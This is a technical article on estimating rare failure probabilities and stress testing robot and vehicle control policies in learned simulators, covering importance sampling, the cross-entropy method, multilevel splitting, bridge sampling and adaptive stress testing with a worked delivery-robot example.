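# Rare-event estimation and stress testing inside learned simulators

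## Learned simulators and the probability of a rare failure

A learned simulator is a model trained on recorded data to predict what happens next when a robot, vehicle or other controlled system acts. Engineers test control software in these simulators because real-world trials are slow and sometimes dangerous. Some of the failures that worry them are very rare, such as one collision in a hundred thousand road crossings, and may never appear in ordinary trials. Rare-event estimation means estimating how often such a failure happens, and stress testing means searching for the circumstances that cause it.

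The software under test is the policy, the rule or trained network that chooses the system's actions. A rollout is one simulated run of the policy from a starting state to an end. At each step, the policy picks an action, and the simulator uses that action and the history to predict the next state or observation, which becomes the policy's new input. Before they start, the testers have to define the failure set, which contains all the rollouts that count as failures. In an aviation example from *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021), a failure occurs when two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. For a hypothetical delivery robot that crosses a road on its own, the failure set contains every rollout that ends in a collision.

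Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, write the learned simulator as a conditional probability distribution, in its simplest form p_θ(next state | current state, action), where θ stands for the trained weights. They contrast it with a simulator built from physical equations, which may carry explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned simulator rests on its data and on the assumption that it generalises beyond them.

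Problems start with rare transitions, changes of state that seldom or never occur in the training data. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a published simulator of a four-legged walking robot. The recording released with the simulator has 10,000 rows, or 200 seconds of walking, and the robot never falls, so every fall is a rare transition for a model trained on that file alone.

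### What the simulator learns

Researchers use "learned simulator" and "world model" for quite different systems, and which parts of a simulated failure come from data depends on the system.

In the most conservative design, engineers write the physics by hand and use learned models only for the behaviour of other road users. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) did this for highway driving. A game engine rendered the camera images and conventional physics moved the cars, while the surrounding drivers were networks trained to imitate motorists in public traffic recordings. During training, a generator network chose driving actions and a discriminator network tried to tell them from recorded ones. O'Kelly and colleagues trained several generators and sampled from the spread between them, so that each rollout could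 contain somewhat different drivers. Crashes in this simulator follow the hand-written physics, but how often other drivers act in ways that lead to a crash depends on the recordings. The paper accepts that its accident probability is "only meaningful insofar as" the data allow an estimate of that behaviour.

Other simulators learn the dynamics too. The Robotic World Model, the system that Singh audited, describes the walking robot with 45 numbers, including the body's velocity and the angle, speed and torque of each joint. It predicts the next 45 from the last 32 states and joint commands, fifty times per simulated second. Small errors can grow because each prediction feeds the next. Related models first compress camera images or other observations into a latent state, a short vector of learned features, and predict how that vector changes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that this compression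 can lose or blur information about hazards and is difficult to audit. A simulator may also predict the failure itself. In the Robotic World Model, a separate network predicts foot contacts and the end of an episode, so, as Singh points out, that network's output determines whether the simulated robot has fallen.

Video generators conditioned on actions go furthest, since they predict the camera's future frames directly. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, write such a model as

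p(v_{t+1:t+H} | o_t, a_{t:t+H−1}, l),

a distribution over the next H frames v, given the current observation o, a sequence of actions a and a goal or language instruction l. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, used Google's Veo video model to test robot policies. For driving, Waymo (2026) announced a generator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that produces lidar as well as camera images. With pictures as the only output, a person or a further model has to judge from the frames whether a collision took place. The pictures can also mislead: a generator may produce convincing footage and still fail to preserve contact between objects, or their continued existence, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*.

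An event missing from a company's own logs may still be present in the training data of a simulator pre-trained on large video collections. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, Waymo claims that Genie 3's pre-training lets it explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet". Even if this is true, it doesn't show whether the simulator generates such events at close to their real frequency.

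The boundaries between these designs are loose. *AutoWorld* (2026), for example, predicts from lidar recordings which parts of a scene will be occupied, and uses those predictions to guide the motion of simulated road users. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) observes that the same learned model can be used both to train a policy and to audit it. According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues, the value of such an audit depends on how independent the simulator is of the policy, and on whether the simulated conditions cover those the policy will meet.

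### Sampling error and model error

The true failure probability, p, is the chance that the policy fails in one run in the world. The simulated failure probability, p_θ, is the chance that it fails in one run inside the learned simulator. Nobody can read p_θ off the trained network, so testers run a finite set of rollouts and compute an estimate, p̂. Adding and subtracting p_θ gives

p̂ − p = (p̂ − p_θ) + (p_θ − p),

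and, because the absolute value of a sum never exceeds the sum of the absolute values,

|p̂ − p| ≤ |p̂ − p_θ| + |p_θ − p|.

The difference between p̂ and p_θ is the sampling error, and the difference between p_θ and p is the model error. Running more simulated rollouts, or choosing them better, reduces only the sampling error.

The two errors can partly cancel in a single study, when they happen to have opposite signs, which is why the last line is an inequality. Averaged over many studies they do not. If p̂ is simply the fraction of N independent rollouts that fail, its average value is p_θ, and the expected squared distance between p̂ and p works out as

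p_θ(1 − p_θ)/N + (p_θ − p)².

As N grows, the part divided by N shrinks towards zero and the squared model error stays where it was.

The crossing robot makes this concrete. Suppose that it can collide in exactly two ways. On route A three independent faults have to coincide: the robot's camera misses an approaching car, its brakes respond late, and the driver fails to slow down. On route B a vehicle makes a kind of movement, say a van reversing over the crossing, that appears nowhere in the 100,000 logged crossings on which the engineers trained the simulator. The probabilities per crossing are these:

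| | In the world | In the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Each fault on route A | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| Collision by route A | 0.02³ = 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.015³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Collision by route B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| Any collision | p = 10⁻⁵ | p_θ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

Adding the routes counts a crossing with both collisions twice, but the overlap is negligible. The robot looks about three times as safe in the simulator as it really is. Each fault rate is a quarter too low in the simulator, and cubing the remaining factor of 0.75 removes more than half of route A's probability. Route A accounts for 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ of the total model error of about 6.6 × 10⁻⁶, and route B accounts for the other 2 × 10⁻⁶.

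### What plain sampling costs

Plain sampling, or plain Monte Carlo, means running the policy N times and counting the failures. Each run is a yes-or-no outcome with variance p(1 − p), so the observed fraction of failures has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). An error of one in a thousand would be excellent for a common event and useless for one that happens once in a hundred thousand runs, so the error has to be measured against p itself. Dividing by p gives the relative standard error,

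√((1 − p)/(Np)).

O'Kelly and colleagues arrive at the same expression and conclude that a relative error of ε takes roughly 1/(pε²) runs. For p = 10⁻⁵ and a relative error of 10%, that is about 10⁷ runs. If a crossing lasts half a minute, one robot would need nine and a half years of uninterrupted crossing to complete them. The precision depends on the number of failures observed, and a relative error of 10% takes about a hundred, however rare they are.

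Inside the simulator, p_θ replaces p in the formula. The robot collides less often in simulation, so the same precision takes about 30 million rollouts. A typical estimate would be about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁶. The true value, 10⁻⁵, is far outside this interval. The interval is correct for p_θ, but it accounts only for sampling error, not for the difference between p_θ and p.

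Testers often want only assurance that p lies below some limit, rather than an estimate of p. The probability that N runs produce no failure is (1 − p)^N, or approximately e^(−Np), which drops to 5% when Np is about 3. N runs without a failure therefore give a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/N, a result statisticians call the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) illustrates it with a new contrast agent used in radiology. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, which bounds the risk at 3/167, or 1.8%. The older agent was known to harm about 0.15% of patients, so the results were compatible with the new agent being twelve times as dangerous.

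Showing that p lies below 10⁻⁵ thus takes 300,000 clean runs. Corso and colleagues give a bound for the zero-failure case based on Hoeffding's inequality, 2e^(−2Np₀²) for a limit p₀, which would require about 18 billion clean runs at the same limit and confidence. The number is so much larger because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded quantity and does not use the fact that a rare yes-or-no outcome varies very little.

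Prior knowledge can reduce the number of trials needed to show that a failure is rare. When Winkler and colleagues started from a prior distribution centred on the older agent's risk, the 95% point after the same 167 patients was 0.11% instead of 1.8%. But most of that reduction comes from the prior, and it is much less obvious where a trustworthy prior would come from for a new policy on a new robot.

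The crossing robot has a true p of exactly 10⁻⁵, so it should fail a test meant to show that p is lower. It would complete 300,000 crossings without a collision about 5% of the time in the real world, as the confidence level allows, but about 36% of the time in the simulator. The rule of three also applies to the training log. If a vehicle movement is absent from 100,000 logged crossings, the 95% upper bound on its frequency is 3 per 100,000 crossings, which is fifteen times the probability of a route B collision.

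### Estimating a probability, finding the likeliest failure, finding any failure

Sampling enough runs to estimate a rare failure directly is often impractical, so engineers steer the simulation towards failures, and the right way to steer depends on what they want to know. Corso and colleagues describe each run by its disturbances x, which are the parts of the environment that vary between runs, such as sensor noise or another driver's choices, and use a model p(x) for their probability. In a learned simulator, the random draws behind each predicted step can serve as disturbances. Falsification looks for any x that makes the policy violate a stated requirement, regardless of how probable x is. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failing x with the highest p(x). Failure-probability estimation computes the total probability of all failing x, which equals the average under p(x) of an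 indicator that is 1 when a run fails and 0 otherwise.

For the crossing robot in its simulator, falsification might stop at any collision the simulator permits, even one in which the brakes respond absurdly late. A search for the likeliest failure would return the most probable timing of the three faults on route A. Estimation would aim at 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, the total probability of every timing that ends in a collision. These results are not interchangeable, because a single failure does not show how often failures occur, and the total does not show an engineer what to repair. Even the likeliest path may account for only a small part of the total when the same collision can happen in thousands of slightly different ways. The searches can still help the estimate, because the failures they find show where to sample more heavily, provided that each rollout then receives an importance weight to correct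 for the change in sampling. All three methods miss route B, since the simulator gives the van's movement a probability of zero.

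## Estimating a failure probability by importance sampling

In the crossing robot's simulator, nearly every rollout from plain sampling ends without a collision. Importance sampling draws rollouts from an altered distribution, called the proposal, in which collisions are common. It then divides each collision's contribution to the estimate by how many times more likely the proposal made that rollout.

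### The estimator and its weights

Write p(x) for the probability that the simulator assigns to a rollout x, q(x) for the probability of the same rollout under the proposal, and 1_F(x) for the indicator that equals 1 when x fails. The simulated failure probability is the sum of p(x) over all failing rollouts. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) gives

p_θ = Σ 1_F(x) p(x) = Σ 1_F(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x).

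The right-hand side is an average under q. Testers can therefore draw N rollouts from the proposal and compute

p̂ = (1/N) Σ 1_F(x_i) w(x_i), with w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The ratio w(x) is the importance weight. The expected value of p̂ equals p_θ, provided the proposal gives nonzero probability to every failing rollout the simulator can produce.

A rollout's probability is a long product. It contains the probability of the starting state and, for each step, the probability of the policy's action and of the simulator's next state. Testers leave the policy alone, so its factors cancel, and the weight becomes

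w(x) = [p(s_0)/q(s_0)] × Π_t [p_θ(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) / q(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)].

The method works on a black-box policy because it doesn't require the policy's action probabilities. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a product of this kind for a four-legged robot, where the proposal picks the next bump or hollow in the ground at each step.

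In the crossing robot's simulator, each of the three faults on route A has a probability of 0.015. Suppose the proposal raises each to 0.5 and changes nothing else. All three now coincide in 0.5³ = 12.5% of rollouts. Each of those collisions has the weight (0.015/0.5)³ = 0.03³ = 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, so the estimate is the observed fraction of collisions multiplied by 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. Its average is 0.125 × 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, which matches the true probability of 0.015³.

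Because every collision has the same weight, the relative error with N rollouts is √(7/N), the same as when plain sampling estimates a probability of 12.5%. Reaching a 10% error takes 700 rollouts, compared with about 3 × 10⁷ for plain sampling. With 70,000 rollouts, the error drops to 1%, and a typical 95% interval runs from 3.31 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.44 × 10⁻⁶. The interval still excludes the true collision probability, 10⁻⁵, because the 40,000-fold gain in efficiency reduces only the sampling error.

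### The ideal proposal

The best possible proposal is the distribution of rollouts given that they fail,

q*(x) = 1_F(x) p(x)/p_θ.

Every rollout drawn from the ideal proposal distribution fails and has weight p_θ, so a single rollout would give the failure probability exactly. For the crossing robot, this distribution sets all three fault probabilities to 1. Each rollout then collides and has weight 0.015³, which is the collision probability the testers wanted to estimate.

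As O'Kelly and colleagues point out, this proposal cannot be used in practice because its formula contains the unknown probability. Drawing from it would also require knowing which rollouts fail before running them. In the example, three particular faults cause a collision by assumption, but testers of a real trained policy would have to discover such combinations.

The failure distribution may also have a shape that no simple formula fits. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) considers a car with noisy sensors at a four-way intersection and proposes training a generative model to sample the failures. Estimating a probability from these samples also requires the generator's density, which is needed to compute the importance weights.

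### Fitting a proposal with the cross-entropy method

In practice, testers choose a family of proposals with adjustable parameters and move it towards q* in rounds. The cross-entropy method is the standard way to do this. It needs a score that measures how close a rollout came to failing, since a pass-or-fail result offers no direction while every rollout passes. O'Kelly and colleagues used the shortest time-to-collision during the drive. Each round has four steps:

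1. Draw a batch of rollouts from the current proposal, starting with the original distribution, and score them.
2. Set a temporary failure threshold that only the most dangerous few per cent of the batch cross. Once the real threshold is within reach, use that instead.
3. Weight each rollout beyond the threshold by p(x)/q(x), so that the selected rollouts reflect what the simulator would produce and not what the current proposal favours.
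4. Refit the proposal to the weighted rollouts by maximum likelihood, usually moving only part of the way from the old parameters.

After the last round, the testers draw a fresh batch from the final proposal and compute p̂. The refitting step approximately minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q* to the proposal. This measure of mismatch becomes very large when the proposal gives little probability to rollouts that are likely under q*. Minimising it is equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy, which gives the method its name.

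For the crossing robot, let the score be the number of faults, with batches of 1,000 rollouts and a cut at the worst 3%. The first batch has about 44 crossings with at least one fault and almost certainly no collision, so the temporary threshold is one fault. Each particular fault is present in about 34% of those 44 crossings, so a full refit raises its probability to 0.34. The second batch then contains about 39 collisions, enough for the threshold to reach the real failure, and the next refit raises all three probabilities to 1, which is the ideal proposal. This took only 2,000 rollouts because the failure has a very simple shape and the family of proposals happens to contain the ideal one.

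The 2018 highway study by O'Kelly and colleagues, now mainly of historical interest, applied importance sampling to a harder case. Five cars with learned drivers surrounded the tested car on a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. Each rollout sampled the vehicles' starting positions, orientations and speeds, along with 404 weights from the last layer of the network that drove the surrounding cars. The weights followed a normal distribution fitted to an ensemble of imitation-trained networks, and O'Kelly and colleagues treated this traffic model as the true distribution. Under the fitted proposal, the surrounding cars boxed in the tested car, and those behind it were 20% faster.

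The speedup of 2 to 20 times reported in the abstract is the ratio of dangerous events produced by the proposal to those produced by plain sampling. Precision depends on the variance of the estimate, which fell by a factor of 2 to 16 for the lidar-based policy used to tune the method. These figures also exclude the 100 rounds of 5,000 rollouts used to fit the proposal. At the strictest threshold, a further 100,000 rollouts gave an estimate of (19.8 ± 8.9) × 10⁻⁶. Plain sampling with all 600,000 rollouts would have given a standard error of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, roughly half as large. For a second policy, which drove from camera images, only 20 rounds of 1,000 rollouts were needed to fit a proposal that produced up to 18 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling.

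The gain was much smaller than in the robot example partly because O'Kelly and colleagues did not let the proposal move the mean of any network weight by more than 0.01. Larger changes risked making the importance weights numerically unstable and the drivers less realistic. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) has since applied related methods, including adaptive stress testing, to a commercial self-driving truck system, and reports failures where plain Monte Carlo found none.

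### Large weights and missed failures

If a proposal changes every step of a long rollout, the weight is a product of hundreds of factors and can vary widely even when each change is small. Suppose a crossing lasts 300 steps and the proposal shifts a normally distributed disturbance by a fifth of its standard deviation at each step. The average squared weight is then e^(300 × 0.2²) = e¹², or about 163,000. A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which estimates how many equally weighted rollouts would give the same precision. In this example, it would tend towards one for every 163,000 rollouts.

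The standard protection is a defensive mixture. Testers draw a share ε of the rollouts from the original distribution and the rest from the proposal:

q_mix(x) = (1 − ε) q(x) + ε p(x).

Since q_mix(x) is never less than ε p(x), no weight can exceed 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the maximum weight is 10, and the crossing robot needs only about 790 rollouts for a 10% error, up from 700.

This bound holds only if the testers choose one distribution at the start and use it for the whole rollout. He and colleagues instead mix the distributions at every step. With the 1% share that they use for the four-legged robot, each factor is at most 100, but the bound on a product of 30 factors is 100³⁰. They warn about such products and add a guard that allows biased sampling only while the accumulated weight stays acceptable. Using about 120,000 weighted rollouts, they estimated that the robot's original policy fails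 in 3.58 × 10⁻⁴ of runs. They calculate that plain sampling would need about 280,000 rollouts to produce a hundred failures. The true distribution was a uniform choice among 10,000 terrain shapes in the hand-written physics simulator MuJoCo.

Neither the cross-entropy method nor a defensive mixture guarantees that the proposal will sample every kind of failure. If the proposal cannot produce some failures, the estimate is too low on average by the probability of those failures, however many rollouts the testers run. If it can produce them but very rarely does, the estimate is correct on average but nearly always too low.

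Suppose instead that the simulator included route B at its true probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶, and that the proposal raised only the three faults on route A. The simulated failure probability would then be about 5.4 × 10⁻⁶. In 70,000 rollouts, there is an 87% chance that the van never causes a collision. The testers would then report about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, plus or minus 2%, and nothing in their data would show that a third of the risk was missing. In the rare case that a study drew a collision with the van and none of the three faults, that single rollout would have a weight of 7.6 and add 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to the estimate, about twenty times the right answer. A 10% defensive share hardly helps, because 7,000 ordinary rollouts are far too few to find an event with a probability of two in a million.

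Mixture proposals, which have several components, can cover several kinds of failure at once, and much recent work develops them. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes the cross-entropy method in terms of these mixtures. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) builds each component from a few dominant directions, for high-dimensional problems. But a component can converge on a failure only if an earlier batch of samples came near it.

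The confidence interval has the same weakness, because testers compute it from the sampled weights. If the sample contains none of the large weights, the interval is narrow. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a finite-sample guarantee, which means its error stays below a stated bound, with a stated confidence, for the number of samples drawn. Such a guarantee covers only sampling error.

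### Approaching the failure in stages

Multilevel splitting avoids having to design a proposal. It writes the rare probability as a product of larger ones, using a score f(x) that falls as the danger grows and thresholds L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K, the last of which marks real failure:

P(f < L_K) = P(f < L₁) × P(f < L₂ | f < L₁) × … × P(f < L_K | f < L_{K−1}).

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) describes an adaptive version. The testers run a batch of rollouts, discard the safest fraction and use the rest to set the next threshold. They replace the discarded rollouts with copies of the remaining ones, then make small random changes to each copy that are consistent with the original distribution. They repeat this until the threshold reaches actual failure, then multiply together the fractions kept in each round to estimate the failure probability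 p. The estimate's relative variance grows in proportion to log(1/p) instead of 1/p.

For the crossing robot, the natural thresholds are one, two and three faults. The stage probabilities are 0.044, 0.015 and 0.0051, and their product is again 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. If the rollouts within and between stages were independent, a 10% error would take about 28,000 rollouts per stage, or 85,000 in total. That is over a hundred times as many as the hand-made proposal needs, but a small fraction of what plain sampling needs. The testers need a score, but they don't have to guess which faults to raise.

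Norden and colleagues applied splitting to OpenPilot, Comma AI's open-source driver-assistance system, in the driving simulator CARLA. They counted a run as a failure if the time-to-collision fell below 0.1 seconds, which includes some near misses. They estimated about one failure in 10⁴ ten-second simulations, or one in 1,250 miles. Splitting reduced the variance up to tenfold for the rarest events, compared with the same number of plain simulations, but plain sampling was better for events more common than about one in a thousand. They then fitted a generative model to the failures found and used it as a proposal. This lowered the variance about a hundredfold, even after they gave plain sampling extra simulations to match the computation used in the search.

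The true distribution again combined a traffic model learned from highway recordings with chosen ranges of weather and starting conditions. CARLA had no radar model, so the simulated car lacked a sensor that most OpenPilot cars carry. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that a car with radar might have avoided some of the crashes, and they state that no search algorithm can correct for a poor simulation environment. Splitting is also limited because it relies on random changes to the copies, which may never lead from one kind of failure to another if the rollouts between them are safe.

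Bridge sampling replaces the hard thresholds with gradual ones. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), give stage k the unnormalised density

ρ_k(x) = p(x) exp(−β_k max(0, f(x) − γ)),

where γ is the failure threshold. Failing rollouts keep their full density, while safe ones lose more the safer they are. Raising β_k from zero moves the sample steadily towards failure. If Z_k is the total mass of ρ_k, the ratio between neighbouring stages is

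Z_k/Z_{k−1} = E_{k−1}[√(ρ_k/ρ_{k−1})] / E_k[√(ρ_{k−1}/ρ_k)],

where E_k means an average over rollouts from stage k. The estimate is the product of these ratios and the fraction of the last stage's rollouts that fail. Each ratio uses samples from both of its stages and is accurate when they overlap. To increase the overlap, Sinha and colleagues trained normalising flows, which are invertible neural networks that turn one distribution into another, to map every stage to roughly the same bell-shaped distribution.

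They gave each method the same budget, between 50,000 and 100,000 simulator calls depending on the problem, and repeated the experiments ten times. The table gives typical relative errors, computed as the square roots of their mean-square errors.

| System under test | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing, first design | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
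| Verified controller for a toy car on a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Racing policy built on a world model | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting did worse than plain sampling on the toy car because the failures form a thin, irregular region that the random changes explore poorly. The racing test compared two policies with nearly identical average rewards, 899 and 903. The first, which is the one in the table, had a catastrophic failure probability well under half that of the second. Plain sampling could not detect this difference within the budget.

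These results are also several years old, and they rest on the paper's stated assumption that the distribution of conditions is known. Sinha and colleagues checked their estimates against 2 million to 50 million plain samples from that same distribution. They warn that differences between this distribution and the real environment could lead to overconfidence in the tested system. Staged methods have continued to develop since. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), for instance, combines nested failure regions with adaptive importance sampling.

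### What the method needs from a learned simulator

Each weight is a ratio of probabilities, and testers cannot compute that ratio for some learned simulators. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) notes that classical importance sampling requires an explicit likelihood, which realistic test pipelines for autonomous systems rarely provide.

Importance weights are easiest to compute when the simulator outputs a distribution at each step, such as a mean and a variance for every number in the next state. Testers can then evaluate both p_θ and the altered distribution at the state they drew. Other simulators return only samples, each computed from random numbers z by a fixed function, x = G(z). Testers can draw z from an altered distribution and weight each sample by the original density of z divided by the altered one. They don't need the density of x, which may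 be impossible to compute when x is a video.

A commercial video generator behind a web interface may offer neither. If a tester prompts it with "a van reverses over the crossing", it may well show a collision, but the tester cannot calculate how much the prompt raised the collision's probability, and so cannot assign a weight to this possible failure.

Diffusion models, the basis of many image and video generators, belong to the second group when testers can run them step by step. Such a model starts from random noise and gradually removes it. The common stochastic version also adds a little fresh noise at each step. Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, push each step towards the rare event. The push shifts the mean of the step's normal distribution but not its variance, so testers can calculate the step's weight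 from the size of the push and the noise drawn, without calling the network again. A sample's total weight is again a product, taken over denoising steps instead of moments in simulated time. When the weights become too uneven, the method copies the heavily weighted samples and drops the lightly weighted ones, much as splitting does.

Subedi and colleagues tested this on an emulator trained on the output of a physics-based climate model. They estimated the probability of a July that is both very hot and very dry in the Pacific Northwest; the test involved no policy. At probabilities of about 3 × 10⁻³, 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, the method needed 9, 47 and 1,413 times less computation than plain sampling for the same precision. The average estimates were within 4% of a reference computed from about ten million plain samples from the same emulator. This agreement shows that the sampling works,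 but not how often such Julys occur in the climate model or in the real world. Subedi and colleagues note that their estimates include any error in the learned network, and that the error from using a finite number of denoising steps grows as the event gets rarer.

Their experiment also shows how much correlations can change a joint probability. At the rarest level, heat and drought coincided 1,384 times as often as they would if they were independent. The crossing robot's three faults are independent by assumption, but low sun could blind its camera and the approaching driver at the same moment. A simulator could then get each fault's rate right and still misestimate the collision probability by a large factor.

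Normalising flows offer both kinds of access. A flow turns a simple random vector u, usually drawn from a standard normal distribution, into an outcome x = T(u), and its density follows from the change-of-variables formula

p(x) = p_u(u) |det J_T(u)|⁻¹,

where J_T is the matrix of derivatives of T. If testers choose the proposal in the space of u, called the latent space, the determinant appears in both densities and cancels, leaving a ratio of two simple ones. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, argue that the search is also easier there. Outcomes that form thin ridges or separate clusters in the original space spread out into a single round cloud.

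Kruse and colleagues trained flows on the outcomes of three conventional simulators: a small wheeled robot, a racing car drifting round a corner, and an F-16 fighter with an automatic system that pulls it out of a dive. They enclosed known or specified failures in ellipsoids and counted a sample as a failure if it fell inside one, so the estimate needed no further simulator runs. They computed the weights from the flow's density. Their reference values, however, came from between one and ten million runs of the original simulators. O'Kelly, Norden, Sinha and Subedi and their colleagues all checked their estimates against plain sampling from the same model.

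The cross-entropy method in latent space gave estimates that were, on average, 4% too low for the racing car, 48% too high for the wheeled robot and 61.5% too low for the F-16. The same search in the original coordinates did worse on the F-16, with an estimate of practically zero. The flow, the ellipsoids and failures that the proposal never reached may all have contributed to the F-16 error, and the experiment does not separate them. A shortage of failures in the training data probably did not cause it, because the F-16 failed in 0.43% of runs and a million training runs would have contained about 4,300 failures. The relative error for the F-16 had a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points over 20 repetitions, so an engineer who saw only the estimates would have had no reason to doubt them.

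## Adaptive stress testing and the most likely failure

The crossing robot's engineers need a plausible example of a collision, as well as an estimate of its probability, to decide what to repair. Adaptive stress testing searches a simulator for the most likely path to failure, usually by reinforcement learning. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues set out the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) and applied it to aircraft. They give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that crash, so finding it is of little use unless such swerves are reasonably common.

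### The problem and its reward

A path is the sequence of disturbances x_0, …, x_{T−1} in one rollout. With the starting state fixed and all the randomness in the disturbances, the path determines everything else that happens. The problem is then to

maximise Π_t p(x_t | s_t) over x_0, …, x_{T−1}, subject to s_T ∈ F,

where s_t is the simulator's state at step t and F is the set of failure states.

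The number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length, so testers cannot try them all. Lee and colleagues turn the problem into a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice, in which an agent observes a state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. Here the agent is an adversary and its actions are the disturbances. After each one, the policy under test responds as it would in any other rollout and the simulator produces the next state. The adversary's reward has three parts:

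- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the rollout ends in failure;
- −d, if the rollout ends without a failure, where d is the miss distance, for example the closest that two vehicles came to each other;
- log p(x_t | s_t), at every earlier step.

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, and the log-probabilities of the steps add up to the log-probability of the whole path, so if two paths both fail, the more probable one scores higher. The miss distance guides the search before it has found any failure, when there would otherwise be no way to tell which safe rollouts came closer to failing.

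The penalty for a safe rollout has to be large. In the crossing robot's simulator, a collision on route A needs three faults with a probability of 0.015 each, so the log-likelihood terms add up to 3 × ln 0.015 ≈ −12.6. For a crossing without faults, the sum is only 3 × ln 0.985 ≈ −0.05. If R_E is zero, d is in metres, and the approaching car stops five metres short of the robot, the crossing without faults scores −5.05, which is still better for the adversary than a collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), which tested a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, avoided this problem by deducting 10,000 for any run without a collision, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian at the end.

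They also replaced the log-likelihood with −log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance lies from its average relative to its usual spread. Under a normal distribution, a disturbance at distance M lowers the log-likelihood by M²/2, so a single disturbance with M = 10 lowers it by 50, and ten with M = 1 lower it by 5 in total. With the replacement, the penalties are 2.4 and 6.9, so the search would favour the single large disturbance, although the ten small ones are vastly more probable.

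### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning

Lee and colleagues solve the decision process with Monte Carlo tree search. The starting state is the root of the tree, and every branch is a disturbance. Each iteration begins at the root and works downwards, choosing at each node the disturbance with the highest value of

Q + c√(log N / n).

Q is the average total reward that has followed this disturbance so far, N is the number of visits to the node, and n is the number of times the search has picked the disturbance there. The second term favours branches the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how strongly. The search occasionally draws a new disturbance at random and adds it as a branch. It caps the number of branches and raises the cap slowly with N, so that it returns to old branches often enough to estimate their value. When the search reaches a state outside the tree,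 it adds that state, finishes the rollout with ordinary random disturbances, and updates the averages along the path. It also stores the best complete path it has seen, which often comes from the random part of a rollout.

The adversary can choose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step, which fixes the disturbance, and return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds from the start. It therefore does not need to see the simulator's state or set the disturbances directly. The simulator only has to output the likelihood of each step, the miss distance, and whether a failure has occurred. This suits proprietary software and learned simulators whose random numbers testers can control. If the simulator cannot output a likelihood, the search may still find failures, but it cannot favor the likely ones.

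Tree search must be rerun for each new starting state. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network that maps the current state to a distribution over disturbances. After each batch of rollouts, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make disturbances followed by high rewards more probable. In the pedestrian test, the network controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. Koren and colleagues report that deep reinforcement learning found collisions that were more likely than those tree search found, and used fewer simulator steps. They attribute much of the gap in likelihood to small sensor errors that remained in the tree search's paths and added up over a long rollout. Both methods exploited the fact that the car ignored pedestrians until they were in the road.

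### Near mid-air collisions

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of approaching aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototypes as compiled software that hid their internal state, so the adversary controlled the simulation by choosing random seeds. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

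The disturbances were the pilots' own changes in airspeed, vertical speed and turn rate. Their probabilities came from an encounter model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had fitted to radar recordings of the entire US airspace. Everything else was deterministic. The sensors had no noise, and pilots obeyed every instruction, the first after five seconds and later ones after three.

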